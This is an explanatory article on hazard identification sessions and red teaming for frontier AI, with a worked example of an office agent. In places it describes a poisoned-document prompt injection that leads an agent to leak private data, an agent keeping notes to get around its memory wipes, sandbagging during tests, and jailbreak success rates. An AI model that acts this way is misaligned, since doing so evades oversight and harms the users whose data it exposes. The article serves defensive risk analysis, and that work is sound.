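# Hazard identification sessions and red teaming for frontier AI

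## What hazard identification and red teaming are

Hazard identification and red teaming are two ways of finding out, before a developer releases a frontier AI system, what harm it could do. Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, together with the software that lets them search the web, run code or act for a user. In a hazard identification session, people from several disciplines meet to study a description of the system and follow a set procedure to list the ways it could lead to harm. In red teaming, testers use the system itself and try to make it behave harmfully. Both practices are older than modern AI. Chemical engineers developed hazard identification sessions, and red teaming came from military exercises and computer security.

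Hazard identification sessions and red teaming are both part of risk management, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. The sessions are for identification. Most testing of AI models falls under analysis, because the developer already has a danger in mind and wants to know how close the model could bring someone to causing it. A developer that only tests therefore relies on a list of hazards from elsewhere, and a hazard missing from that list can be missed at every later stage.

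### Hazard, event, consequence and risk

The definitions here come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), as collected by Ziosi and colleagues. A hazard is a source of potential harm. It is a property, condition or state that can do damage once something activates it. High voltage and pathogens are examples. An event is an occurrence or a change in circumstances, and it may have several causes and consequences. A consequence is an outcome of an event that affects objectives.

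The standards define risk in two ways. ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good effects as well as bad ones. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. Hazard identification needs the safety definition because its sessions look only for possible harms.

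Suppose a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in hospital software. That ability is the hazard, and it harms no one by itself. The event is a criminal using the model to break into a particular hospital. The consequences include cancelled operations and perhaps deaths. The risk depends on how likely this sequence is and how severe the consequences would be. If the developer restricts access to a few vetted security firms, the risk falls but the hazard is unchanged.

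ISO also uses a wider term, risk source, for anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with other things. Confusion over who may stop a release is a risk source, although it is not inherently harmful. Participants who look only for dangerous properties of the model will miss risk sources in the organisation around it.

Some methods define "hazard" differently from ISO. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) uses Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a technique that maps who or what controls each process in a system. In STPA, a hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss in a worst-case environment. By this definition, "the agent sends confidential code outside the company" is a hazard, but "the model is good at writing code" is not. A team has to agree on one definition before adding to the hazard log, the record of every hazard raised,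 or the entries will not be comparable.

### Sessions, red teaming and model evaluation

In a hazard identification session, a facilitator leads the meeting and keeps to the procedure without arguing for a view. The session uses prompts to generate ideas, such as "what if" questions or guide words like "no", "more" or "late". It produces a log of each hazard's causes, consequences, safeguards and owner, and the reason for closing it or keeping it open. A session doesn't require a working model, so a developer can hold one before training begins.

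*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026), a study by the non-profit SaferAI, distinguishes two forms of red teaming. Structured red teaming covers kinds of harm chosen in advance, such as help with chemical weapons. Open-ended red teaming looks for dangers, or routes to a known danger, that nobody has yet identified.

A model evaluation is a test with fixed tasks and a scoring rule. Unlike a red teamer, who adapts to each reply, an evaluator keeps conditions constant so that scores from different models can be compared. Ziosi and colleagues stress that capability evaluations measure what a model can do, which is only one component of risk. Small changes in prompting can also shift the scores, and testers may miss some of a model's capabilities if they give it less computing time or poorer tools than later users will. OpenAI's *Frontier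 Governance Framework* therefore treats the result of a single round of elicitation (the effort to bring out a model's full ability) as a lower bound on capability.

People in a hazard identification session find hazards by reasoning and can be wrong about what the model will do, while red teamers get evidence by testing but can try only what occurs to them. Each group should therefore use the other's findings to revise its own list. Suppose a company lets an AI agent do research tasks and wipes its memory between them. Someone in the session asks what would happen if the wipe failed, so the red team tests the wipe. The testers find that it works, but they also notice that the agent has been leaving notes for itself in a shared file, so information survives anyway. (Mylius derives both failures, among others, on paper for a setup of this kind.) The session members then have to ask which other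 safeguards rely on the agent forgetting.

Stelling and colleagues made this return path one of their grading criteria. Under this criterion, a company that finds a new danger in open-ended red teaming should then do new risk modelling, which is a step-by-step analysis of how harm could come about. Their example is evidence of instrumental reasoning, where a model pursues an intermediate aim, such as gaining resources, because it helps with some other goal. Such a finding would probably require changes to several risk models. Of the twelve companies they graded, NVIDIA scored 10% on this criterion and the other eleven scored zero.

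### Origins

Engineers at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the 1960s. It spread through the chemical industry in the 1970s, the decade when an explosion at the Flixborough works in England killed 28 people. A HAZOP team goes through the drawings of a plant section by section and applies guide words to quantities such as flow and pressure. For "no flow" in a cooling pipe, the team discusses what could block the pipe, what would overheat and what would warn the operators.

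The term "red team" comes from war games in which part of one's own side plays the enemy. American planners in the Cold War used red for the Soviet side. By the 1970s the United States armed forces were also sending "tiger teams" to break into their own computers, and security firms later sold this as a service.

Researchers began red teaming language models in 2022, when DeepMind used one model to write attacks on another and Anthropic had people write attacks by hand. Success is harder to judge with language models than in computer security, where an intruder who reads a protected file has clearly succeeded. A red teamer who gets an offensive or dangerous answer from a chatbot still has to decide whether it counts as harm, and how much.

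### Why frontier AI strains these methods

A HAZOP team looks for deviations from design intent. The method therefore suits a cooling pipe, which has a specified purpose. A general-purpose model has no complete statement of what it is for, so guide words such as "more" or "late" are hard to apply. Ziosi and colleagues note that established practice begins by making the intended use explicit, but that this is not enough for frontier AI, because foreseeable misuse also matters and methods for anticipating it are immature.

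Frontier AI also lacks failure statistics. American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours, and British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable. Engineers can work to such figures because their industries have long records of parts, people and accidents. AI incident databases rely largely on voluntary reports, which favour incidents that drew public attention. Safeguards are almost as new as the models, so participants in a session cannot just record that a filter is in place and assume that it works.

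Developers also learn much of what a model can do by testing it after training, whereas an engineer knows roughly what a pump can do before installing it. Stelling and colleagues point out that capabilities may improve quickly and unpredictably, and that a model might hide a dangerous ability during tests, a behaviour called sandbagging. Participants in a session held before training therefore rely partly on guesses about the model, and they need to meet again once test results are available.

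Finally, other people choose how a model is used. Customers connect it to their own data and tools, and some train it further for their own sector. Ziosi and colleagues observe that many harms emerge only at that stage, yet many company frameworks focus more on what the model can do and tends to do than on the access and tools it will have.

Mylius grants that the inside of a model is hard to analyze, but points out that hazards also arise in the system around it, which includes input filters, monitors, human reviewers, and the team with authority to shut a deployment down. These parts have stated functions, so analysts can ask, without understanding the network's parameters, what happens if a shutdown order comes late. This answers the complaint about design intent fairly well, but it helps less with uses that customers have yet to invent.

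### What developers publish about their practice

Most of the public evidence comes from safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will identify and control severe risks. Mylius found that the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI mention workshops and exercises with experts, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but do not describe a systematic method for identifying hazards.

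Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Their two criteria for open-ended red teaming require a commitment to look for unknown risks before release, with details of the time, resources, access and expertise involved. One criterion, which carries 70% of the weight, covers the company's own search, and the other covers a search by third parties. A framework scores zero on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject, and 10% if it only acknowledges it.

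| Company | Known risks covered | Unknown risks: own search | Unknown risks: third parties | Risk modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 38% | 0% | 0% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 63% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| G42 | 25% | 10% | 0% | 15% |
| Meta | 18% | 0% | 0% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind | 43% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Amazon | 13% | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| xAI | 25% | 0% | 0% | 31% |
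| NVIDIA | 18% | 10% | 0% | 14% |
| Magic | 25% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Naver | 13% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Cohere | 10% | 0% | 0% | 9% |

Amazon is the only company that scores above zero for third parties. On the two criteria combined, it scores 10%, NVIDIA and the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 score 7% each, and the other nine companies score zero. Amazon and G42 earned their marks for indicating that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA earned its marks for saying that it might test for emerging risks. Some companies score higher for noticing new risks after release, including Meta at 63%. That commitment is useful, but the public is already using the model by then.

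A company that scored zero may still do the work, because the graders read only the frameworks. They mention that Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in 2022, but they gave no credit because they could not tell whether the practice had continued. A company may also break a written commitment. xAI committed in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report of those results. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write G42's framework. Neither SaferAI's role nor the possible gap between frameworks and practice changes the overall pattern much, because the criteria require only a published commitment and almost no company had made one.

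Several developers have revised their frameworks since SaferAI graded them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, now includes much of what was missing from the earlier frameworks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), signatories follow a structured process to identify systemic risks and develop scenarios for each. Their model evaluations should include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Every signatory must also always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; offensive cyber operations; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

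The frameworks have changed unevenly. In an assessment using evidence up to 3 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute credited Meta with more detail on risk identification and threat modelling. Its panel gave Anthropic the highest grade for safety frameworks, a B−, and gave DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. Those grades also cover risk analysis, treatment and governance, so they cannot show whether the near-zero scores on open-ended red teaming have risen.

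Google DeepMind (2025) said its risk assessments included "systematic risk identification", and version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, has a section with that heading. Anthropic limited the first Risk Report under its revised policy to "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". In April 2026, Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board of directors, to request external review of such reports. A reviewer could ask which risks the report left out.

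OpenAI's documents have moved both toward and away from searching for new risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* promised a dedicated workstream for finding "unknown unknowns", new categories of risk as they emerged. The second version, of April 2025, is the one that scored zero. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that it applied only to specific, named and measurable threats. In the governance framework it wrote to meet the new laws, OpenAI claims to have "a variety of structured processes" for identifying systemic risks but names none. Its four risk categories are the same four that the Code prescribes, and it calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory. This suggests that the law shaped the list more than any session did. OpenAI also says it "may" seek input from outside experts, which falls far short of the commitment to an outside search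 before release that SaferAI's third-party criterion requires.

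## Setting the scope and choosing a method

The organiser of a hazard identification session has to set the scope before the participants meet, and then choose a technique that suits it. Participants look for hazards in the system as they understand it. If half believe that an AI agent can send e-mail and half believe that it can only write drafts, they will disagree about hazards that involve sending messages.

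### What to fix beforehand

The organiser records the scope on a sheet of one or two pages, starting with the exact version of the model, because further training or compression can change how a model behaves. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) apply a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries to AI. They ask assessors to record the version, the date they used it and the kind of access they had. Assessors also state whether the analysis covers a single build, a family of versions or a whole product line with its future releases. A wide scope avoids repeated sessions, but participants then have to guess about models that do not exist yet.

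The organiser next lists the system's tools and permissions: what it can read, change, send and run, and whose account it uses. Safeguards should go on the sheet as assumptions. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a wrong assumption about the system's behaviour or safeguards can invalidate a whole assessment, and that assessors often leave such assumptions unwritten. If the organiser has written "a person approves every outgoing message", someone can check later whether that was true.

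The system can harm people other than its users, though users are the easiest to list. Ziosi and colleagues cite the IEEE 7010 standard, whose list for self-driving cars includes drivers, pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates. The organiser should also list foreseeable misuse alongside the intended use. Most organisations do not do this systematically.

The deployment setting is harder to describe, because a product may combine one company's model with another company's software and a third company's data. Ziosi and colleagues found no standard way to list these dependencies or to say who is responsible for each connection, so hazards can be missed where the parts meet. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, a review of techniques from other industries, give a workable rule from STPA: the system includes only parts over which the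 organisation has some control. Everything else is the environment, and the organiser writes down what the team assumes about it.

The sheet also needs to include a time period, because rare events become likely over a long enough time. Participants with different periods in mind can disagree about the risk even if they agree on the facts. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking a confidential file each week, independent of other weeks. The chance of at least one leak in *n* weeks is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 5% over one year and 23% over five.

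Finally, the organiser lists the losses, which are the outcomes that the organisation wants to prevent, and the documents that participants will receive. The documents should include a system diagram, a list of the system's permissions and the results of earlier tests. According to Ziosi and colleagues, AI standards also recommend incident reports on similar systems, usability studies and interviews with experts.

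### The model alone or the deployed system

A team can study the model by itself or together with its tools, safeguards and users. For an agent that reads e-mail, for example, a team that studies only the model will ask what the model knows and how it tends to behave. The team may record that the model can write malicious code, invents facts, and sometimes obeys instructions hidden in a text that a user asks it to summarise.

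A team that studies the deployed agent will ask where such a text could come from and what the agent could do next. Wisakanto and colleagues trace a case in which an attacker plants a document with hidden instructions in the collection that an agent consults. The agent later retrieves the document while handling an ordinary query and forwards private data to an outsider. E-mail makes the attack easier, since anyone who knows the address can send the agent text.

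Some hazards at this level do not require a fault in the model. An employee may have had access to salary records for years without knowing it, and an agent with the same access will find them in seconds. A tired employee may approve messages without reading them.

A team that studies only one deployment can miss hazards that arise in others. Accountants are unlikely to ask their e-mail agent about pathogens, so a team studying an accountancy firm has little reason to consider biological weapons. The developer has to consider them because it sells the same model to other customers. Wisakanto and colleagues make a related criticism of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Assessors may define a context narrower than the real one, and the analysis then misses hazards outside it.

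A developer therefore needs one analysis of the model and another for each main kind of deployment. Ziosi and colleagues want the log to show the scope, assumptions and method behind its entries, along with later changes, so that readers can tell which analysis produced each entry.

### An example: the office agent

The office agent is an invented product. A developer plans to sell it to businesses, and the first customer is an accountancy firm with 200 employees. An employee gives the agent a task in ordinary language, such as finding the unpaid invoices and reminding the clients. The agent then reads the employee's e-mail, edits files on the firm's shared drive, and writes and runs short programs. A second AI model, the monitor, checks each action before it takes effect. The developer and the firm hold a session together before the pilot starts, with this scope sheet:

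| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and version | Office agent 1.0, with one fixed build of the model. Any new model, tool or permission reopens the analysis. |
| Intended use | Sorting and drafting e-mail, updating spreadsheets and reports, analysing the firm's data |
| Foreseeable misuse | An employee uses the agent to search for colleagues' private files. An outsider sends it instructions by e-mail. Someone has it write malicious code. |
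| E-mail | Reads the employee's whole mailbox, including attachments. Sends messages freely inside the firm, and outside it only with the employee's approval. |
| Files | Reads, edits and deletes anything on the shared drive that the employee can open. The firm makes nightly backups and keeps them for 30 days. |
| Code | Runs programs in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) that can reach the shared drive and one public library of software packages |
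| Memory | Keeps notes between tasks in a file that it can edit |
| Assumed safeguards | The monitor can block any action. The employee reads a message before approving it. A log records every action. An IT administrator can suspend the agent at any time. |
| People affected | Employees, clients and their staff, and anyone who writes to the firm |
| Setting | Confidential client data. Employees may start a long task and go home. |
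| Period | One year from the first day of the pilot |
| Losses that count | L1: confidential information reaches someone with no right to it. L2: the firm loses or corrupts records. L3: the firm or a client loses money. L4: the agent harms people or computers outside the firm. |
| Outside the scope | Other customers, and the model's knowledge of weapons, which the developer analyses separately |
| Documents supplied | System diagram, permission list, standing instructions to the agent, test results for the model and the monitor, incident reports on similar products |

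Participants may question any entry. If someone doubts that the backups work, the doubt goes into the hazard log with the name of a person who will check them.

### Comparing the techniques

IEC 31010, the international standard on risk assessment techniques, covers HAZOP, SWIFT, FMEA, fishbone diagrams, taxonomies and scenario analysis, but not STPA. In the table below, the effort ratings for SWIFT, fishbone diagrams, taxonomies and STPA follow Koessler and Schuett. The others are rough estimates based on how many items a team has to work through.

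| Technique | Input needed | Effort | What it finds | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAZID (free structured brainstorming) | Outline of the system and its use | Low | Prominent hazards, with first ideas about events and safeguards | Anything that nobody present thinks of |
| SWIFT (structured what-if) | Description of the main steps in the work | Fairly low | Problems in how people and the system work together | Detailed faults within a step |
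| HAZOP (guide words) | Detailed diagram, with the intended behaviour of each part | High | Deviations, such as a missing, late or repeated action | Harm from a system that behaves as intended |
| FMEA (failure modes of parts) | Full list of parts and their functions | High | Effects of a single part failing | Harm from parts that each work correctly but interact badly |
| Fishbone diagram (causes traced back from one event) | One chosen event and some categories of cause | Low | Technical, human and organisational causes of that event | Feedback loops, and causes outside the chosen categories |
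| STPA (control loops) | Map of who or what controls each process | High, including the time to learn it | Unsafe or missing commands, and misleading feedback | Hazards that involve nothing on the control map |
| Taxonomy-led analysis | An organised list of kinds of risk | High to build, moderate to apply | Whole categories that participants would have forgotten | Hazards that fit no category |
| Scenario writing | Main trends or causes, and people who know them | Low to high | Ways in which causes combine, and wider consequences | Futures that the writers did not choose to explore |

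The differences in effort can be large. Suppose a HAZOP team divides the office agent into ten parts, considers three quantities for each part and applies seven guide words to each quantity. That makes 210 prompts, or ten and a half hours at three minutes each.

Koessler and Schuett recommended scenario analysis, fishbone diagrams and taxonomies, and recommended STPA less strongly because it is complex. They did not recommend the other four techniques in the table. They argued that HAZID needs another technique to make it concrete. SWIFT resembles the fishbone method, but the fishbone method gives participants more freedom because it has no set guide words. HAZOP and FMEA come from work on hardware reliability and may be too simple for catastrophes with many interacting causes.

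That early recommendation concerned catastrophic risks to society, and it fits the office agent less well. Koessler and Schuett themselves wrote that companies should reconsider hardware techniques if they come to use one AI system to keep a dangerous one in check, and techniques for routine human work if employees have to oversee a dangerous system. The office agent is a milder case, but it has a monitor, and its users approve messages as part of their daily routine. Guide words also prompt a team to ask about a late approval even when nobody would have raised it in free discussion.

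STPA's advantage over other techniques is still contested. Its inventors claim that it has identified more causes of accidents, but Koessler and Schuett report that it may lead teams to different causes rather than additional ones. If so, a team should use STPA alongside another technique. Koessler and Schuett advise starting with a bow-tie diagram, which shows the causes of an event on one side, its consequences on the other and the safeguards in between, and keeping STPA for complex issues.

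Taxonomies are useful partly because a team can combine their categories to find new risks. Koessler and Schuett started with a general classification of global catastrophes in which the only AI example was weaponisation. They combined its entries and arrived at a second example, in which food supplies collapse after coming to rely entirely on AI systems that people trust too much. But a good taxonomy takes a lot of work to build (Google DeepMind's taxonomy of language model risks had 23 authors) and will still have gaps. Koessler and Schuett advise companies to keep at least two taxonomies of catastrophic risks and to update them regularly, for example every three or six months.

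IEC 31010 recommends using several techniques and a variety of viewpoints for new and highly uncertain problems. For the office agent, a team could start with a taxonomy to find neglected categories, hold a SWIFT session on the daily work, and then apply STPA to approval, monitoring and shutdown. Fishbone diagrams suit the worst losses, because working backwards from a loss may reveal causes that participants missed when working forwards. Red teaming cannot replace these steps. *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) summarises a workshop for British policymakers, whose participants thought red teaming was useful for assessing known risks but limited in identifying unknown or chronic ones.

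### Matching depth to resources

Few teams can examine everything in detail. Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth over depth, arguing that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Their method has eleven protocols, called assessment maturity levels, and a team picks one before it starts.

All the levels use the same taxonomy. It has four categories: capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances (the access, tools and settings that let a system act) and impact domains (individuals, society and the biosphere). Within these are ten groups, which contain about sixty narrower aspects. Agency, for example, is a group, and persistence of intent is one of its aspects. Four of the eleven levels show the range:

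| Level | What the team assesses | Further analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AML-010 | Each group | None |
| AML-110 | Each group, with its aspects in mind | None |
| AML-120 | Each group, with its aspects in mind | Second-order effects, such as interactions |
| AML-221 | Each aspect separately | Second-order effects, and how harm spreads through society |

Wisakanto and colleagues recommend AML-120 for a standard assessment. Much of the work at the deeper levels comes from examining interactions, because *n* items form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten groups make 45 pairs and sixty aspects make 1,770. The accountancy firm might reasonably stop at AML-010. The developer has more reason to use AML-120, since a hazard it overlooks will reach every customer.

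Each assessment has a code giving its level, the version of the method and whether one person or a team did it, so readers can tell a quick assessment from a thorough one. The workbook that implements the method was an alpha version in initial user testing when the paper appeared. A higher level therefore means more work, but it is not yet known whether it finds a larger share of the hazards.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

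A developer that signs the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has limited freedom to choose which hazards to analyse. It must always consider four named risks and use the Code's structured process to identify other systemic risks.

The Code also names kinds of risk source, which Ziosi and colleagues list as a model's capabilities, its propensities (such as a tendency to invent facts), its affordances, and other sources such as its configuration and context. An analysis of the model alone would leave out much of the risk that comes from affordances and context.

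Of the four named risks, offensive cyber operations and loss of control are the most relevant to the office agent. The four do not include corrupted business records. Corrupted spreadsheets at one accountancy firm would hardly count as a systemic risk, but the same fault in an agent that thousands of firms rely on might. A developer that considered only the four named risks would not be prompted to assess this possibility.

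## Choosing the people

A guide word such as "late" is useful only if someone in the session knows what happens at the accountancy firm when an approval comes late. Similarly, red team testers can recognise a harmful answer only if they know enough about the subject or the people it would hurt.

### Roles in a session

A hazard identification session has seven roles to fill, and one person can sometimes take two.

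| Role | Task | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitator | Plans the session, leads the team through the procedure and keeps time | The team skips prompts or spends the afternoon on the first interesting problem |
| Scribe | Writes each hazard and decision in the log as the team agrees it | People remember different decisions, and nobody can check why the team closed an entry |
| System engineers | Explain how the model, tools and safeguards work and how they could fail | The team guesses at what the system can do |
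| Safety specialist | Knows the technique and past accidents, and questions each safeguard | "A person approves it" passes as a complete answer |
| Subject experts | Judge consequences in their own field, such as fraud or data protection | The team misjudges how bad an outcome would be |
| Someone who knows the users | Describes how people really work, including their shortcuts | The team analyses the written procedure instead of the real one |
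| Outsider | Doubts what everyone else takes for granted | Assumptions shared across the company go unchallenged |

Most of these roles come from engineering. BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001), the British edition of the international HAZOP standard, requires every study to include the viewpoints of the designer and the user, but allows specialists to attend only part of it. If a contractor designed the system, the team should include people from both the contractor and the client. For the office agent, that means people from both the developer and the accountancy firm.

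Leaving out one group of engineers can waste time. *Hazard & Operability Studies*, a company's guide to the method, describes two departments that corresponded at length about whether to redesign a control system. They could have settled it in a few minutes if both had attended the session.

The BSI list has no separate outsider and relies instead on a study leader who is not closely associated with the project. In *Risk Assessment 9. HAZOP*, a set of slides for an engineering textbook, Haugen and Rausand explain that an independent leader has no responsibility for the process or for operating it. But the leader must not argue for a view, so a team studying an AI system should have someone else argue that the monitor will miss things, preferably someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the release.

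BSI allows the leader to also act as the recorder in some cases. This requires one fewer person, but the leader then has to write while watching the discussion. *Human factors in the HAZOP process*, an information sheet from the Western Australian government, recommends detailed written records because memory is prone to error and bias. Recording software can help, but NSW Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) warn that it does not replace an experienced chair and secretary. The same caution applies to automatic transcription, because someone still has to write down what the team decided.

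### How many people

BSI recommends the smallest team that has the necessary skills and experience, because larger teams work more slowly. This generally means at least four people and rarely more than seven. NSW Department of Planning suggests about five to eight, so that engineers, managers and operating staff are all present and the team does not overlook events through lack of expertise. Haugen and Rausand's basic team for a chemical plant has seven people, including the leader and secretary, and they add operators, maintenance engineers or suppliers when the process calls for them.

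The current edition of the international standard, from 2016, no longer gives a number. It notes instead that the team should represent all relevant areas of knowledge, according to *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017), a review by the consultancy Primatech. Primatech presumes the drafters did not want to set a norm that would be wrong for some studies.

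The two aims conflict for frontier AI because the relevant knowledge spans biology, computer security, law, psychology and other fields. Adding an expert for each field would leave each person little time to speak. In a two-hour session, six people have an average of 20 minutes each, while fifteen have eight minutes. A developer can instead keep a core team of about six and call in specialists for the parts that concern them, or hold a separate session for each field with the same facilitator and scribe.

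### Who belongs on a red team

A proposal for a research workshop, *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Shaw and colleagues, 2024), lists contracted experts, permanent employees, volunteers, crowd workers and ordinary users among the people who do red teaming. These groups' skills differ enough that one group can't easily replace another.

Subject experts can tell whether a plausible answer is correct and dangerous. A microbiologist, for example, would notice that a protocol is missing an essential step. Security testers know how to get past defences and combine small faults into a serious attack. Crowd workers, hired online for short tasks, can make many attempts at moderate cost. People from affected groups may recognise a slur, a scam or bad advice that looks harmless to others. Speakers of other languages can check whether a safeguard works outside English.

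*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025), which argues for broader teams, cites earlier work showing that most testing is limited to English. It also cites a finding that most employees who do red teaming have limited knowledge of languages, culture, history, law or ethics.

### How real teams were made up

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) gives the best early description of a red team. Anthropic recruited 324 crowd workers in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork. The Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations with a model and could finish at least two sets an hour. In total, the crowd workers produced 38,961 attacks.

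About 50 people made roughly 80% of those attacks. They averaged more than 600 attacks each, compared with fewer than 30 for the others. The headcount of 324 therefore overstates how many people's ideas shaped the results. Of the 115 workers who answered a survey on their background, none was under 25 and only one was Hispanic. About two thirds had a college degree, twice the share in the general population.

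OpenAI relied more on experts. By its own account, it worked with more than 50 outside experts for GPT-4 in 2023, in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security. For GPT-4o, in 2024, it used more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its flagship model, describes internal and external testing for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. Much of the reported testing uses automated attackers, including one called GPT-Red. OpenAI derived some of these attackers from its internal red-teaming exercises, and they adapt over several turns.

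The choice of attackers also matters when they are programs. A model may learn to resist the attackers used in its training and remain vulnerable to a different one. OpenAI therefore generated half the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test with an attacker kept out of training. It also worked with an outside firm, Gray Swan, which tried 1,810 selected attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

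### Whether composition changes the findings

Ganguli and colleagues could not test whether people of different backgrounds found different harms, because they had collected the data anonymously. They did compare their results with those of an earlier red team of selected experts, who tested OpenAI's image generator, DALL·E 2. Both teams found bias, harassment and misinformation. The experts also reported copyright and trademark problems, which Ganguli's crowd workers did not uncover or consider. This fits the idea that experts notice different things, but the evidence is weak because an image generator also has different faults from a chatbot.

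The choice of workers also affected Anthropic's safeguards, which came to rely partly on the workers' judgement of harm, especially that of the 50 busiest. Ganguli and colleagues did not define "harmful". After each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic used these choices to train a model that scored replies for harm, and then used that model to help make other models safer.

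Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) give the closest look at working teams in *Organization Matters*. They interviewed 17 people in or close to red-teaming work in China. Only two were women, and more than half had less than a year's experience. Of the thirteen who gave a team size, ten worked in teams of ten or fewer. One participant described a government project with six junior red teamers and seventeen senior engineers defending the system. Another worked in a red team of four part-time interns.

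Participants thought familiarity with the developers limited what they found. One said that red teamers who know how a model was trained look for faults that follow from the training, which makes them predictable and less creative. Others had to keep to lists, including one of four to five thousand sensitive terms, and test whether the system would repeat the listed items.

Subject experts did not always know the users either. A company building a therapy chatbot consulted psychologists, who suggested standard questionnaires. Users found these confusing or unsatisfying when a chatbot sent them, so the company had to shorten them. Few participants drew on research with users. When Ren and colleagues asked participants whom their work protected, the answers were vague and inconsistent.

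These are opinions about what helps or hinders red teaming, from a small and inexperienced sample in one country. Ren and colleagues did not compare how many hazards differently composed teams found in the same system. Their interviews are useful for identifying problems to look for in a team, but they can't show how much any of those problems reduces the number of hazards found.

### The strain on testers

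Red teamers may spend their days reading or watching violent, sexual or hateful material, some of which they had to prompt the model to produce. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that repeated exposure to such content has caused psychological harm to crowd workers and content moderators.

Most of the companies in the Chinese interviews offered no formal psychological support. One participant said that "we have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health". Images and video were especially hard to deal with. At one company, men who disliked reviewing AI-generated pornography left or moved to other work, and managers gave the task to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. That account comes mainly from one of the two women in the study, so it does not show how common the practice is.

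Anthropic's crowd workers reported a much better experience. After consulting specialists in online safety, Ganguli and colleagues put clear warnings in the instructions and encouraged workers to choose topics within their tolerance for risk. In surveys and informal feedback, workers said they enjoyed the task, and they reported no significant negative emotions. They worked with text and could stop after any set of five conversations, while an employee may have to label images all day. People who found the task upsetting may also have left early.

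An employer can copy the warnings and the free choice of topics, and can also limit daily exposure, rotate people between tasks and pay for access to a counsellor. When people choose their own topics, the ones nobody wants may go untested, so the team leader should keep a list of these and look for willing specialists or use automated attackers. Automation reduces exposure but doesn't end it, because people first have to label disturbing material to train many of the tools.

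### Small expert teams or broad participation

Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming has become too narrow. They want technical staff to look for faults in the model, policy experts to look for conflicts with regulation, ethicists to examine its values and subject specialists to assess its effects in practice. Their main reason is that many failures arise from how people, organisations and models interact, which a team of engineers may not see. Supporters of public participation can add that users bring languages and habits that no small team has. In 2023 the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest public AI red-teaming exercise.

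The case for small expert teams is strongest for weapons and serious cyberattacks. Most volunteers can't judge whether instructions for making a pathogen would work, and those who can may pose the greatest risk if they see them. Opening an unreleased model to thousands of strangers also makes leaks more likely. A few people may do most of the work in a large crowd, as Anthropic's figures show, though a limit on attacks per person would spread it more evenly.

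People who favour small expert teams and people who favour broader groups are often thinking of different harms. A developer should use a small vetted team when recognising the danger takes rare technical knowledge or when the findings are dangerous. It should use a broader group for bad advice, discrimination and everyday errors, because the people affected may be better judges of those harms than experts are. A general-purpose model needs both kinds of team, and having many testers in one area does not make up for having none in the other.

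### A staffing plan for the office agent

For the office agent, a session team of seven would cover every role:

| Role | Person |
|---|---|
| Facilitator | An experienced HAZOP leader from outside both companies |
| Scribe | An employee of the developer who works on another product |
| System engineer | The engineer responsible for the agent's tools and permissions |
| Safety specialist | A member of the developer's safety team who knows the test results for the model and the monitor |
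| Subject expert | The firm's IT administrator, who runs the backups and can suspend the agent |
| Someone who knows the users | An accountant who sends invoices and reminders every week |
| Outsider | An auditor or security specialist with no stake in the pilot |

A data protection lawyer and the engineer who built the monitor should be available by phone. The accountant should not be a senior partner, because a partner may know the firm's rules better than its everyday practice, and their presence may discourage junior staff from disagreeing.

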